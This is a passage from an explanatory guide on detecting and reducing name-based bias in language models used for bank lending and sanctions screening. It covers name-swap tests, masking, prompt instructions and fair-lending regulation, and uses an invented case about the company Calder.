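5. Split each report into single claims and record which ones the model added, dropped or reworded between versions.
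6. Look for each claim's source in the file, and check that the source supports the claim itself and doesn't merely mention the same people.

For Calder, part of the comparison might look like this invented example:

| Simon Hartley | Yusuf Karahan | Support in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Both suppliers are in Spain | Both suppliers are in Spain | Invoices |
| No mention of Turkey | Possible exposure to political risk in Turkey | None |
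| Has never missed a payment | No mention of payment record | Bank statements |
| The owner has full control | Control is concentrated in one person | Ownership record |

Checking the Karahan report's claims against their sources catches only the warning about Turkey. The other claims are well sourced, but the report omits the best evidence given for Calder and makes sole ownership sound like a problem. A reader can see these differences only by comparing the two reports.

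Two averages summarise the results across files:

- unsupported claim gap = unsupported adverse claims per report under Karahan − the same figure under Hartley
- omission gap = listed favourable facts missing per report under Karahan − the same figure under Hartley

Reports vary a good deal between runs, so comparing one report under each name proves little. If the Turkish warning appears in 14 of 20 reports under Karahan and 2 of 20 under Hartley, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. A difference of 6 to 3 on another claim could easily be due to chance. As with verdicts, comparing many claims produces some false alarms, and drawing a conclusion about the system requires testing files from many companies.

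## Reducing the effect of names

If a bank finds that swapping names changes a model's judgments, it can tell the model to ignore the name, hide the name from it, or split the work so that only the steps that need the name receive it. Telling the model to ignore the name is the easiest to try because it adds only a sentence to the prompt.

### Asking for an unbiased decision

Bowen and colleagues added the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" before both questions in their mortgage prompt and reran the same 6,000 versions of the applications through GPT-4 Turbo. The 8.5-point approval gap between Black and white applicants disappeared at both low and high credit scores. The interest rate gap fell from 35 basis points to 14.

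The instruction also lowered the interest rates the model recommended, by about 11 basis points for White applicants and about 32 for Black applicants. Bowen and colleagues then tried telling the model to comply with fair lending laws. That removed about 70% of the approval gap but only 30% of the interest rate gap, so the legal wording worked less well than the plain one.

Cook and Kazinnik warn that prompts such as the "no bias" instruction may mask bias without removing it. They infer this from traces of race in many of the models' internal layers, not from a test of the instruction. They did find that a small change to the prompt can greatly alter the racial gap. Given only a credit score and a stated race, Mistral v0.3 charged Black applicants 31 basis points more when the prompt called it a white loan officer, and 37 basis points less when the prompt called it a Black one.

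Closing the gap in verdicts helps applicants, who receive the verdict and never see the model's internal numbers. But this result covers only one model and one prompt, and Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage test showed that new wording can bring out a gap in a model that had almost none. It makes sense to include the instruction and to test it like any other setting.

The evidence is thinner for names. Bowen and colleagues tested the instruction only on GPT-4 Turbo, and only with race stated outright. A surname is less definite, and so may be harder for the model to ignore, than a line reading "Race: Black". Some newer models slightly favour Black names or women in hiring tests, and nobody seems to have checked whether the same instruction might push them further in that direction.

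Cook and Kazinnik prefer steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity. On full applications that stated race, it cut Llama 3.1 70B's average gap from 32 basis points to 9.5. When the clue to race was a university instead, the gap fell from 16 to 7, but the number of applicants with different rates fell only from 22 to 20 out of 197. However, the researchers adjusted the model only while it read one group's applications, so a lender copying the method would have to tell the system each applicant's race. Bowen and colleagues note that American mortgage lenders collect that information for later checks but are not allowed to use it in the decision.

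### Asking the model to set its knowledge aside

Preventing memory shortcuts requires a different instruction. Wang and Song added a reminder that the person in the text might share a public figure's name but was not that figure, and should be labelled only from the text. The reminder reduced to zero the cases in which GPT-5.6 Luna supplied a celebrity's occupation, age or country from memory.

It also made Luna worse at reading gender from pronouns, lowering its accuracy from 85.9% to 77.7%. Its "cannot determine" answers rose by only about three points, so most of the drop seems to come from wrong labels. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were almost unaffected.

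The reminder would be false for applicants that really are well-known companies. A bank could instead write "use only the evidence in this file, whoever the applicant is", but it would have to test that wording itself.

Telling a model to ignore what it has learned can fail badly. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010, then asked for US growth rates for later years. When this limit appeared only in the standing instructions, the answers were off by an average of 0.05 percentage points, which is far too accurate for a forecast. When the question repeated the limit, the model declined to answer 38 times out of 51. An investment firm that tests a model on old documents has the same problem, because the model may have learned what happened afterwards.

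*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) let models put a question to a fresh copy of themselves, leaving out race and gender. This eliminated the bias when the models used it, but they seldom did. When told to ignore race and gender, a Qwen model consulted its copy 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 24% of the time. GPT-4.1 also left gendered pronouns in up to a third of its questions to the copy. Using a program to mask every file avoids leaving the model to choose whether to hide the information.

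### Masking and what it leaves behind

Masking removed the same memory shortcuts in Wang and Song's experiment. It also raised accuracy on stated gender to 100% in all three models, since the pronoun was then the only clue. But the test's design partly ensured this success, because replacing both "Sheryl Crow" and her control name with a placeholder makes the two texts identical, and nothing else in these short stories pointed to the singer.

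Business documents contain many other clues. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked an earnings call by the furniture company Ethan Allen, replacing names, places, dates and figures. The text still mentioned design centres, a retail division and production delays, and GPT-4o correctly identified the company, quarter and year. Across many masked calls, it correctly named the company in 66% of calls by large firms, 40% by medium-sized firms and 32% by small firms. It identified Apple, Meta and Microsoft every time.

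Even when a company's name is masked, a loan file can reveal it through product names, street addresses, registration numbers, email domains and exact sales figures. A search tool can also reveal the name by returning a page that contains it. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a test of AI trading agents, addresses this with a program that lets the agent ask about a stock by its alias, looks up the real stock, and masks the result before the agent sees it. Models that tried to identify the masked stock and date got both right at most 1.5% of the time.

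Masking can also remove information that the model needs. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, measured this with 7,382 earnings calls held after GPT-4o-mini's training data ended. The model rated how good each call was for the company's value, and the researchers checked how closely the ratings followed the share price that day. They masked the calls with two standard name-recognition programs and with GPT-4o-mini.

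| Masking tool | Companies still identified | Weakening of the link to share prices |
|---|---:|---:|
| Small name-recognition program | 82% | 5% |
| Larger name-recognition program | 57% | 6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19% | 2% |

The tool that hid companies best also removed the least information, so a bank can mask companies well without losing much information. The loss also depended on which model read the text. When GPT-4o rated text masked by the larger program, the link weakened by about 20%.

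Removing numbers, company names and people's names were among the most damaging changes, while removing place names made little difference. Wu and colleagues give the example of an annual income of $10 million, which would be terrible for Apple but excellent for a firm that had never made a profit. A lender can solve this by keeping the figures and including earlier years, so that the file shows whether £110,000 is a good result. The loss from removing company names is harder to make up, because the lender has to add any useful background back as sourced facts.

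### Rewriting the text as economic logic

Lopez-Lira and colleagues tried a more drastic form of masking. They had GPT-4o describe how a piece of news might affect a company, leaving out specifics, and then masked any names that remained. "Amazon Launches Kindle in Mexico" became a statement that launching product x in location x could expand company 1's market and reduce its costs per unit.

From these rewritten headlines, GPT-4o predicted whether the shares of seven large technology companies would rise or fall that day. It was right between 50.6% and 57.9% of the time. It could never name the exact date of the news, but it could name the company from 2% of the time for Nvidia to 52% for Tesla. Without matching forecasts from the original headlines, it is hard to tell how much useful information the rewriting lost.

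The model that does the rewriting still receives the name, a weakness that matters more for judging people and small firms. The Kindle headline doesn't mention costs per unit, so the model added that idea. If it were rewriting Calder's file, it could turn the name "Karahan" into "the company may face political risk abroad", and the next model would treat this as a fact about an anonymous borrower. Rewriting may suit news about large companies, but a loan file must keep its figures and sources.

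### Comparing masked and unmasked answers

A bank can also run the model on both the original and masked versions of a text and look for disagreements. Wang and Song did this for every text and used the answer from the masked version whenever the two answers differed.

| Model | Texts flagged | False alarms where the text supported an answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
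| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6.3% | 1.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.6% | 0.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 12.5% | 0.1% | 96.5% | 99.9% |

Most of Luna's flags probably concerned gender, which it also guessed from ordinary first names.

The check doubles the number of model calls. For important decisions, sending disagreements to a person is safer than always accepting the masked answer, because masking may remove relevant information. For 400 applications, this would produce 50 reviews at Luna's rate and about 6 at Gemini's. Loan verdicts will probably cause more false alarms than these simple labels did, because some verdicts change even when the bank resubmits an unchanged file. Running each version several times and comparing the majority verdicts would remove many of these false alarms.

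The reviewer should see the masked file first, since people react to names too. If the masked file still reveals which company it is about, the model can give the same wrong answer for both versions, and the check won't flag it.

### Asking how much the model had to assume

The loan officers' question about foreign deposits left room for guessing, and the models guessed from names. To reduce this guessing, Toles and colleagues designed a method called CRIT. The model lists every transaction that might be relevant, states what it must assume to include each one, and rates its confidence in each from 1 to 5. A rating of 5 means the model needs no assumptions. A program then deletes every transaction rated below 5.

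CRIT narrowed the average gap between English and non-English personal names from 58.3 points to 33.1. Nearly all of the remaining gap came from names in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script, which the models still flagged 55% of the time. When the same names were written in Latin letters, the rate fell from 53% to about 3%, and no model flagged any Spanish or French name. CRIT therefore worked much better for ordinary American bank statements, which print names in Latin letters, than the 33.1-point gap suggests.

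The average also combines very different results from individual models. GPT-5.5's gap fell from 42 points to zero, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's stayed at 58 because CRIT reduced flags by 40 points for both English and non-English names. For company names, the gap grew from 70 to 78 points in Claude and from 64 to 84 in Kimi K2.6, because CRIT removed more flags from English names than from non-English ones.

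Deleting uncertain items removes some relevant ones. The share of transaction questions on which GPT-5.5 missed at least one relevant payment rose from 1.3% to 7.7%. Overall accuracy improved in six of the seven models and fell in DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers chose the cut-off of 5 by trying several on Gemini, so a bank should choose its own, based on whether a missed payment or a needless query is worse for it.

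### Dividing the work

A bank can also handle identity and merit in separate steps, and mask names only in the later ones.

| Step | Who does it | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the right person or company? | Rules compare dates and identity numbers, and a model compares spellings | Visible |
| What does the file state? | A model fills in fixed fields, each with a source or "not stated" | Visible |
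| Is the application sound? | A second model reads only the completed fields | Masked |
| Do the answers agree? | A program compares repeated runs, and a person reviews disagreements | Masked at first |

Rules are better than models at exact comparisons, as Huyut's sanctions test showed for dates. Models also have trouble comparing amounts. Toles and colleagues examined 36 wrong answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave to questions about lists of transactions. Ten were failures to match values, such as accepting rent payments that totaled more than the application stated.

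No published study seems to have tested this whole sequence, so the evidence for it comes from tests of its parts. The sequence can also fail in ways that a single model would not. If the first step attaches a namesake's fraud conviction to the customer, the third step receives only "Person 1 has a fraud conviction" and cannot detect that the article concerns someone else. The first step therefore has to include any uncertainty about the match in its output, and a person should review unresolved matches before the application is judged.

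The extraction step can let bias back in, because the model that extracts the facts sees the names. It might omit a good payment record under one name but include it under another, and the model judging the application would not receive the missing record. Using fixed fields limits this, and so does running a name swap on the extraction step alone.

Each person needs the same placeholder in every document. If "Yusuf Karahan" becomes Person 1 in the accounts and "Y. Karahan" becomes Person 2 on an invoice, one person will look like two, which could raise a false suspicion of fraud. Masking must also preserve relationships that matter, such as "brother of Person 1". A bank should also check whether its masking tool misses Turkish names more often than English ones, because that would leave customers with Turkish names less protected.

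### A combination for Calder

For Calder's £150,000 application, a rule first compares the company's registration number with the public register and the director's birth date with the sanctions list. A model judges only whether "Yusuf Karahan" could be a spelling of "Yousef Karakhan". If the birth dates conflict, the bank clears the alert and keeps it out of the credit file.

The extraction model then records the profit, sales, debts, payment terms and payment history for all three years, with a page reference for each. It also records that both suppliers are in Spain. It lists Emre Karahan's £8,000 as "loan from a relative of the owner, by British bank transfer", with no mention of foreign funds, because the statement contains no evidence of any.

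The file given to the judging model uses the labels Company A, Person 1, Supplier 1 and Supplier 2. It leaves out Oldham because the warehouse there isn't collateral, and its filename is a number. Under the prompt, the model must make an unbiased decision based only on the listed facts, and it may answer "cannot determine". The prompt doesn't need the namesake reminder because the file contains no names to recognise.

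At first, the bank runs both the masked and unmasked files. Suppose the masked version supports £150,000 and the unmasked one £120,000, and this difference is larger than the variation between repeated runs of either version. An underwriter reads the masked file for a stated fact that would justify the lower figure and, finding none, approves the full £150,000. If such disagreements are rare over several hundred applications, the bank can start running both versions only for a random sample.

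Once the bank has established which articles in the adverse media search concern Mr Karahan, it can mask his name before a model rates how serious the conduct was.

Every part of this arrangement depends on the model and prompt that the bank tested. A change to one component calls for new tests of whatever depends on it:

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| New model version | The name swap, with and without the instruction, looking for gaps in both directions, and whether the model can identify companies in masked files |
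| New wording or role in the prompt | The name swap on clear, mixed and silent files, and accuracy on facts the file states |
| New masking tool or file format | Names that slip through, by origin and script, and the consistency of placeholders |
| New extraction fields | Facts omitted or added under each name |
| New search tool or matching cut-off | Missed matches and false alarms for each type of spelling, and articles about namesakes |

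The 27 matched Calder files are few enough to run after every change, and the bank would detect a large new effect within minutes. Detecting a shift of a point or two takes the full set of applications, so the bank should run that set before using any new model to assess customers.

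## What regulators expect and what to record

A bank that has measured and reduced the effect of names may still have to explain its decisions to a regulator, a court or a customer it refused. None of the rules described here requires a name-swap test on a language model, but the results can be useful evidence under several of them, and one American rule on lenders' own tests describes a very similar test.

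### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders in the United States to discriminate on grounds that include race, religion, national origin, sex and age. It covers loans to companies as well as individuals. Regulation B, which implements the Act, also forbids discrimination based on these characteristics in a company's officers. A company like Calder in the United States could therefore complain if a lender cut its credit line because of its director's Turkish name.

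*Disparate treatment* means treating an applicant differently because of a protected characteristic. *Disparate impact* means applying the same rule to everyone when it disproportionately harms a protected group and has no sufficient business reason. If a lender offers Simon Hartley £150,000 and Yusuf Karahan £120,000 on otherwise identical files, the issue is disparate treatment. If it refuses every company whose director has less than ten years of credit history in the country, the issue is disparate impact, because the rule excludes many recent immigrants. A name swap can detect disparate treatment but not disparate impact, because changing only the name doesn't change whether an applicant passes the ten-year rule.

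For almost fifty years, Regulation B recognised claims of both disparate treatment and disparate impact. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April, removed disparate impact. The agency adopted the text it had proposed in November 2025, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it. The change took effect on 21 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

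The dispute is mainly about wording. The CFPB notes that the housing law bans actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a home, which refers to effects, while ECOA has no such phrase. Opponents cite a statement in a 1976 Senate report that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives. The CFPB also argued that the threat of impact claims pushes lenders to balance outcomes by race. Opponents replied that the CFPB had given no example of this, and that intent is hard to prove when an AI model makes the decision.

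Courts will ultimately decide what the Act means, and Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether they will agree with the CFPB. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on 29 October 2026. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* calls this the second challenge. Whatever happens to the rule, disparate-impact claims over mortgages remain possible under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court recognised such claims under that Act in 2015.

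### When a reaction to a name is illegal

Under the new official commentary, a neutral criterion violates the Act only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people on that basis. How this applies to a language model is debatable. A lender could argue that it never chose names as a criterion and that the model learned to use them in training. An applicant could answer that the model reacted to national origin, so the criterion was never neutral. The applicant could also cite an older Regulation B comment, unchanged by the 2026 rule, under which disparate treatment is illegal even without a conscious intent to discriminate.

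The applicant seems to have the better argument if the lender already knew that names affected the model's results. A bank that finds a 4-point gap when it swaps names and keeps using the model unchanged can no longer say that the effect was an accident.

Statistics alone may not settle a disparate treatment case. Industry groups asked the CFPB to state that unequal outcomes can't by themselves establish disparate treatment, but it declined and left the question to the courts. A single applicant who lost a loan because of a name could have a claim even if the average gap is small and the model favoured that name on other files.

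The four-fifths ratio carries little legal weight in lending. It comes from 1978 employment guidelines, and Regulation B contains no such threshold. The ratio measures impact, not treatment, so a lender can pass it and still have treated someone differently because of a name. Failing it doesn't necessarily mean the lender broke the law.

### Reasons for a refusal

Regulation B requires lenders to give refused applicants the specific, principal reasons, and those reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered. A reason such as "did not meet our internal standards" is too vague. Consumers receive the reasons, or a notice that they can ask for them, within 30 days. A company with annual revenue above $1 million, such as Calder, has to request the reasons in writing.

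Two CFPB circulars, from 2022 and 2023, explained how this duty applies to complex algorithms and AI. The 2023 circular, reprinted in the Federal Register (CFPB, 2024), dealt with lenders that tick reasons on a sample form even when the reasons don't fit the case. The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 circular among the documents withdrawn at the same time. The duty is part of Regulation B and still applies.

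If the model approves the same application under the name Hartley, a refusal letter that cites weak cash flow doesn't give the real reason. Swapping the names can reveal this, but it can't show which association with the original name caused the refusal.

Some name effects will never lead to a letter explaining the decision. If a name effect lowers the bank's offer to Calder from £150,000 to £120,000 and Calder accepts, Regulation B treats the result as an agreed counteroffer, so the bank doesn't have to explain the £30,000 difference. Only the bank's own tests are likely to find the effect.

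### Privilege for a lender's own tests

Lenders may hesitate to test for discrimination if others can use the results against them, so CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* makes the results of certain voluntary tests privileged. Agencies and applicants generally can't obtain or use them to prove a violation of ECOA.

A test qualifies only if the lender designs and uses it specifically to check its own compliance with the Act, and if it creates information that isn't available from loan files. The rule expressly includes tests with fictitious applicants, with or without matched pairs. The 27 invented Calder files fit this description well. Renamed copies of real applications are a less clear case, because the model's verdicts on them are new information but a statistical analysis of existing loan files doesn't qualify.

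The protection has conditions:

- If the results show that a violation is more likely than not, the lender must correct the cause. It can't excuse itself on the ground that the applicants were invented.
- The lender loses the privilege if it voluntarily discloses the results or uses them in its defence, so a clean name swap can't be both confidential and a shield.
- The method, scope and dates of the test are never privileged.
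- The privilege doesn't apply in a case brought only under state law, and tests that a government requires don't count as voluntary.

Corrective action might mean changing a policy, improving oversight or offering credit to someone the lender wrongly refused. A lender that tested with only invented applicants doesn't have to search its past files for affected customers to keep the privilege. It may still want to, because fixing the model doesn't help people it has already turned down.

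### Model risk guidance and the states

American bank supervisors have long published guidance on validating models, but the current version leaves out language models. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announced on 17 April that the three federal banking agencies had replaced their 2011 guidance. The new text excludes generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that other AI models remain covered. The guidance therefore covers a decision tree that scores Calder's payment history, but not the language model that reads the whole file and recommends a credit line.

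The guidance isn't enforceable, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also rescinded a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering compliance and said they would ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI. Language models are still subject to supervision. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that supervisors can criticise poor risk management when it leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. A discriminatory loan decision could be such a violation.

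Some states are moving in the opposite direction from the federal government. Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, reports that fourteen attorneys general issued guidance on 17 September saying they would keep enforcing civil rights law, including in lending. New Jersey has its own disparate impact rule. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, describes the industry's objection that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids.

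In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over its lending model. The state alleged that Earnest had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate of each applicant's college, and had failed to test for such effects. Swapping applicants' names would not have revealed the problem, because the college would have stayed the same.

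### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes systems as high-risk if they assess individuals' creditworthiness, or if they assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. It makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The exception removes only the high-risk duties, so discrimination and data protection law still apply to a fraud model. It also shouldn't cover a model used mainly to score borrowers just because a bank has added a fraud check to it.

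Calder is a company, so a model that assesses only its accounts is probably outside this category. If the model also judged whether Mr Karahan could honour a personal guarantee, that judgment would look much more like an assessment of an individual's creditworthiness.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 (Euronews, 2025), but an amending regulation postponed them. That regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start date for this category as 2 December 2027.

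From then on, developers will have to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and banks will have to assess how a credit-scoring system would affect people's fundamental rights before using it. The Act prescribes no particular test. A name swap would be useful evidence for both tasks, but it can't show that the training data were sound. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that the amendments extend the legal basis for processing certain personal data to detect bias. A name swap on invented people largely avoids the need to process such data, since the tester never has to record a real customer's ethnicity.

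EU law bans direct and indirect discrimination by ethnic origin in services, but a difference in treatment linked to someone's background doesn't always count. In 2017, the EU Court of Justice found no ethnic discrimination when the Danish lender Jyske Finans asked a car-loan customer for extra identification because he was born in Bosnia. The court reasoned that a country of birth doesn't by itself establish ethnic origin. A surname is arguably a stronger signal, but a claimant who relies on a name swap should still have evidence of what the names suggest to readers.

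### Human review and sanctions guidelines in the EU

The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation applies from 10 July 2027. Article 76(5) lets banks base decisions on automated processes, including AI, subject to safeguards. As Huyut explains, there must be "meaningful human intervention" when a bank decides to start, refuse or continue a business relationship, or to increase or reduce its checks on a customer. The customer can get an explanation of the decision and challenge it.

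Clearing a single alert may not count as such a decision. But if the alert was the last obstacle to opening an account, the decision to open the account does count. A reviewer who approves every recommendation within seconds is very unlikely to satisfy the requirement. Reviewers can learn from name-swap results where the model is unreliable, such as on Turkish spellings of Arabic names, but the results can't prove that anyone used this information when reviewing a case.

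The European Banking Authority has also published two sets of guidelines on sanctions controls, which have applied since 30 December 2025. It expects firms to calibrate their screening systems to their own exposure and to test them regularly. It doesn't specifically ask for a name swap. Testing how well the system recognises different spellings of listed names fits the guidelines' purpose, though it can't show that the bank's customer records are complete.

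### The United Kingdom and Singapore

Calder's application falls under British law. The Equality Act 2010 bans discrimination by race, including ethnic and national origins, in the provision of services. It also covers indirect discrimination, the British counterpart of disparate impact. A tribunal held in 2015 that a company can bring a claim if it suffers because of the protected characteristic of someone associated with it. That case concerned a law firm partnership, but the reasoning could help a company refused credit because of its director's origin.

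Most of the consumer protection rules wouldn't help Calder, because a loan to a limited company isn't regulated consumer credit. The Bank of England's principles on model risk are more relevant. Since May 2024 they have applied to banks that use their own models to set capital requirements. Their definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, so they can cover a language model that writes a credit recommendation, while the American guidance does not. The principles are supervisory expectations and don't require name swaps.

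Singapore relies mainly on principles. Since 2018, its financial regulator has advised firms not to let AI systematically disadvantage individuals or groups without justification, and to justify any use of personal attributes. In November 2025, it proposed fuller guidelines on AI risk that cover generative AI. Swapping names can reveal a disadvantage, but the firm would still have to decide whether it was justified.

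### Catching listed people without excluding others

Sanctions authorities care first about missed matches. In 2019, OFAC reached a $466,912 settlement with Apple, whose software had failed to match "SIS DOO" with the listed company "SIS d.o.o." The Bank of Scotland fine in the UK also involved a spelling that the software missed. A bank can't defend such a failure by saying it wanted to treat all names alike.

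The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, requires countries to apply targeted sanctions without delay. Countries must also have procedures to release funds that a bank froze because the owner shares a name with a sanctioned person. In February 2025, the FATF revised its standards to emphasise that controls should be proportionate to risk, partly to stop banks from excluding customers unnecessarily.

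These aims conflict if the bank tries to equalise false alarms by moving its cut-offs. Requiring a closer match for Arabic names would flag fewer innocent customers but miss more listed people. Accepting a weaker match for English names would even out the false alarms only by flagging more innocent people.

Better evidence about each customer can help on both counts. In Huyut's test, escalating every fuzzy-matching alert would have sent 135.5 innocent customers per 1,000 to an investigator. The birth-date rule cut this by 82% without wrongly clearing any listed person whose test record was correct. A stricter rule that cleared everyone without an exact date match spared no more innocent customers but missed 49% of the flagged listed people, because the test data deliberately included small date discrepancies for about half of them.

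A bank may also need to handle some names differently to give customers equal protection. Storing several Latin spellings of an Arabic name, or setting a separate cut-off for Devanagari script as Gopal and colleagues did, corrects a weakness in how the software compares text. Setting cut-offs by a customer's presumed ethnicity is much riskier legally, because the bank would have to classify people by origin and treat them differently on that basis.

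The same rules lead to different uses of a name swap:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Role of a name swap | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | Binding; the 2026 change faces lawsuits | Useful evidence; can qualify as a privileged self-test | Intent, or the impact of a neutral policy |
| US model risk guidance | Non-binding; excludes generative AI | Not mentioned | That the model is sound overall |
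| State disparate impact rules | Binding where adopted; New Jersey's faces a lawsuit | Useful for part of the question | That a neutral policy has no unfair impact |
| EU AI Act, credit scoring | In force; high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 | Not mentioned; useful for bias testing | That the training data are sound |
| EU anti-money-laundering regulation, Article 76(5) | Adopted; applies from 10 July 2027 | Not mentioned; useful to reviewers | That human review was meaningful |
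| European Banking Authority guidelines | Guidance, applicable since December 2025 | Not mentioned; spelling tests are useful | That customer records are complete |
| UK Equality Act | Binding | Useful evidence | The absence of indirect discrimination |
| Singapore's AI principles | Non-binding | Useful evidence | That a disadvantage is justified |
| Sanctions law and FATF standards | Sanctions law binds firms; FATF standards address countries | Not required; spelling tests are useful | That no listed person got through |

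### The test record

A good record lets someone who wasn't involved repeat the test and understand what the bank did about the result. Loan verdicts and sanctions matches need separate records because they have different standards of success. Separate records also help an American lender because, when a test has several purposes, only the part that checks compliance with ECOA is privileged. Within that part, the lender should keep the results apart from the description of the method, which isn't privileged. Regulation B requires the lender to keep its self-test records for 25 months.

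The entries below are invented. The loan column uses the 400-file test of Hartley and Karahan.

| Field | Loan verdicts | Sanctions screening |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out whether the director's name changes the verdict; largest acceptable shift is 2 points | Find out whether spelling changes the miss rate; largest acceptable difference is 1 point |
| System | Exact model version, prompt, settings and dates; web search off | Search software, cut-off, model version, prompt and date of the sanctions list |
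| Names | Simon Hartley and Yusuf Karahan; what British readers and the model inferred from each; no namesakes found | Arabic-origin names as listed and in Turkish spelling |
| Files | 400 matched applications, with the share of clear and mixed cases; differences checked by program | 1,140 listed people under each spelling, plus innocent namesakes |
| Results | 326 approvals for Hartley and 310 for Karahan; net shift 4.0 points (95% interval 1.1 to 6.9); flip rate 9%, against 6% for unchanged reruns; no refusals to answer | Listed spelling: 23 missed (2.0%). Turkish spelling: 46 missed (4.0%). False alarms recorded separately for each |
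| Limits | One name per group, so the result doesn't cover Turkish names in general | Doesn't cover Cyrillic or Chinese names |
| Decision | Mask names before the model judges the file; review recent refusals. Retest on 2,000 files: 62 flips towards Hartley, 58 towards Karahan; net shift 0.2 points (90% interval −0.7 to 1.1), so the system passes | Store known spelling variants; send every doubtful name to a person; no approval until a retest passes |
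| Responsible person | Name, date and reasons, including any fix the bank considered and rejected | The same |
| Retest when | The model, prompt, masking tool, file format or lending policy changes, or a customer complaint suggests a name effect | The model, search software, cut-off or list format changes, or the bank discovers a missed match |
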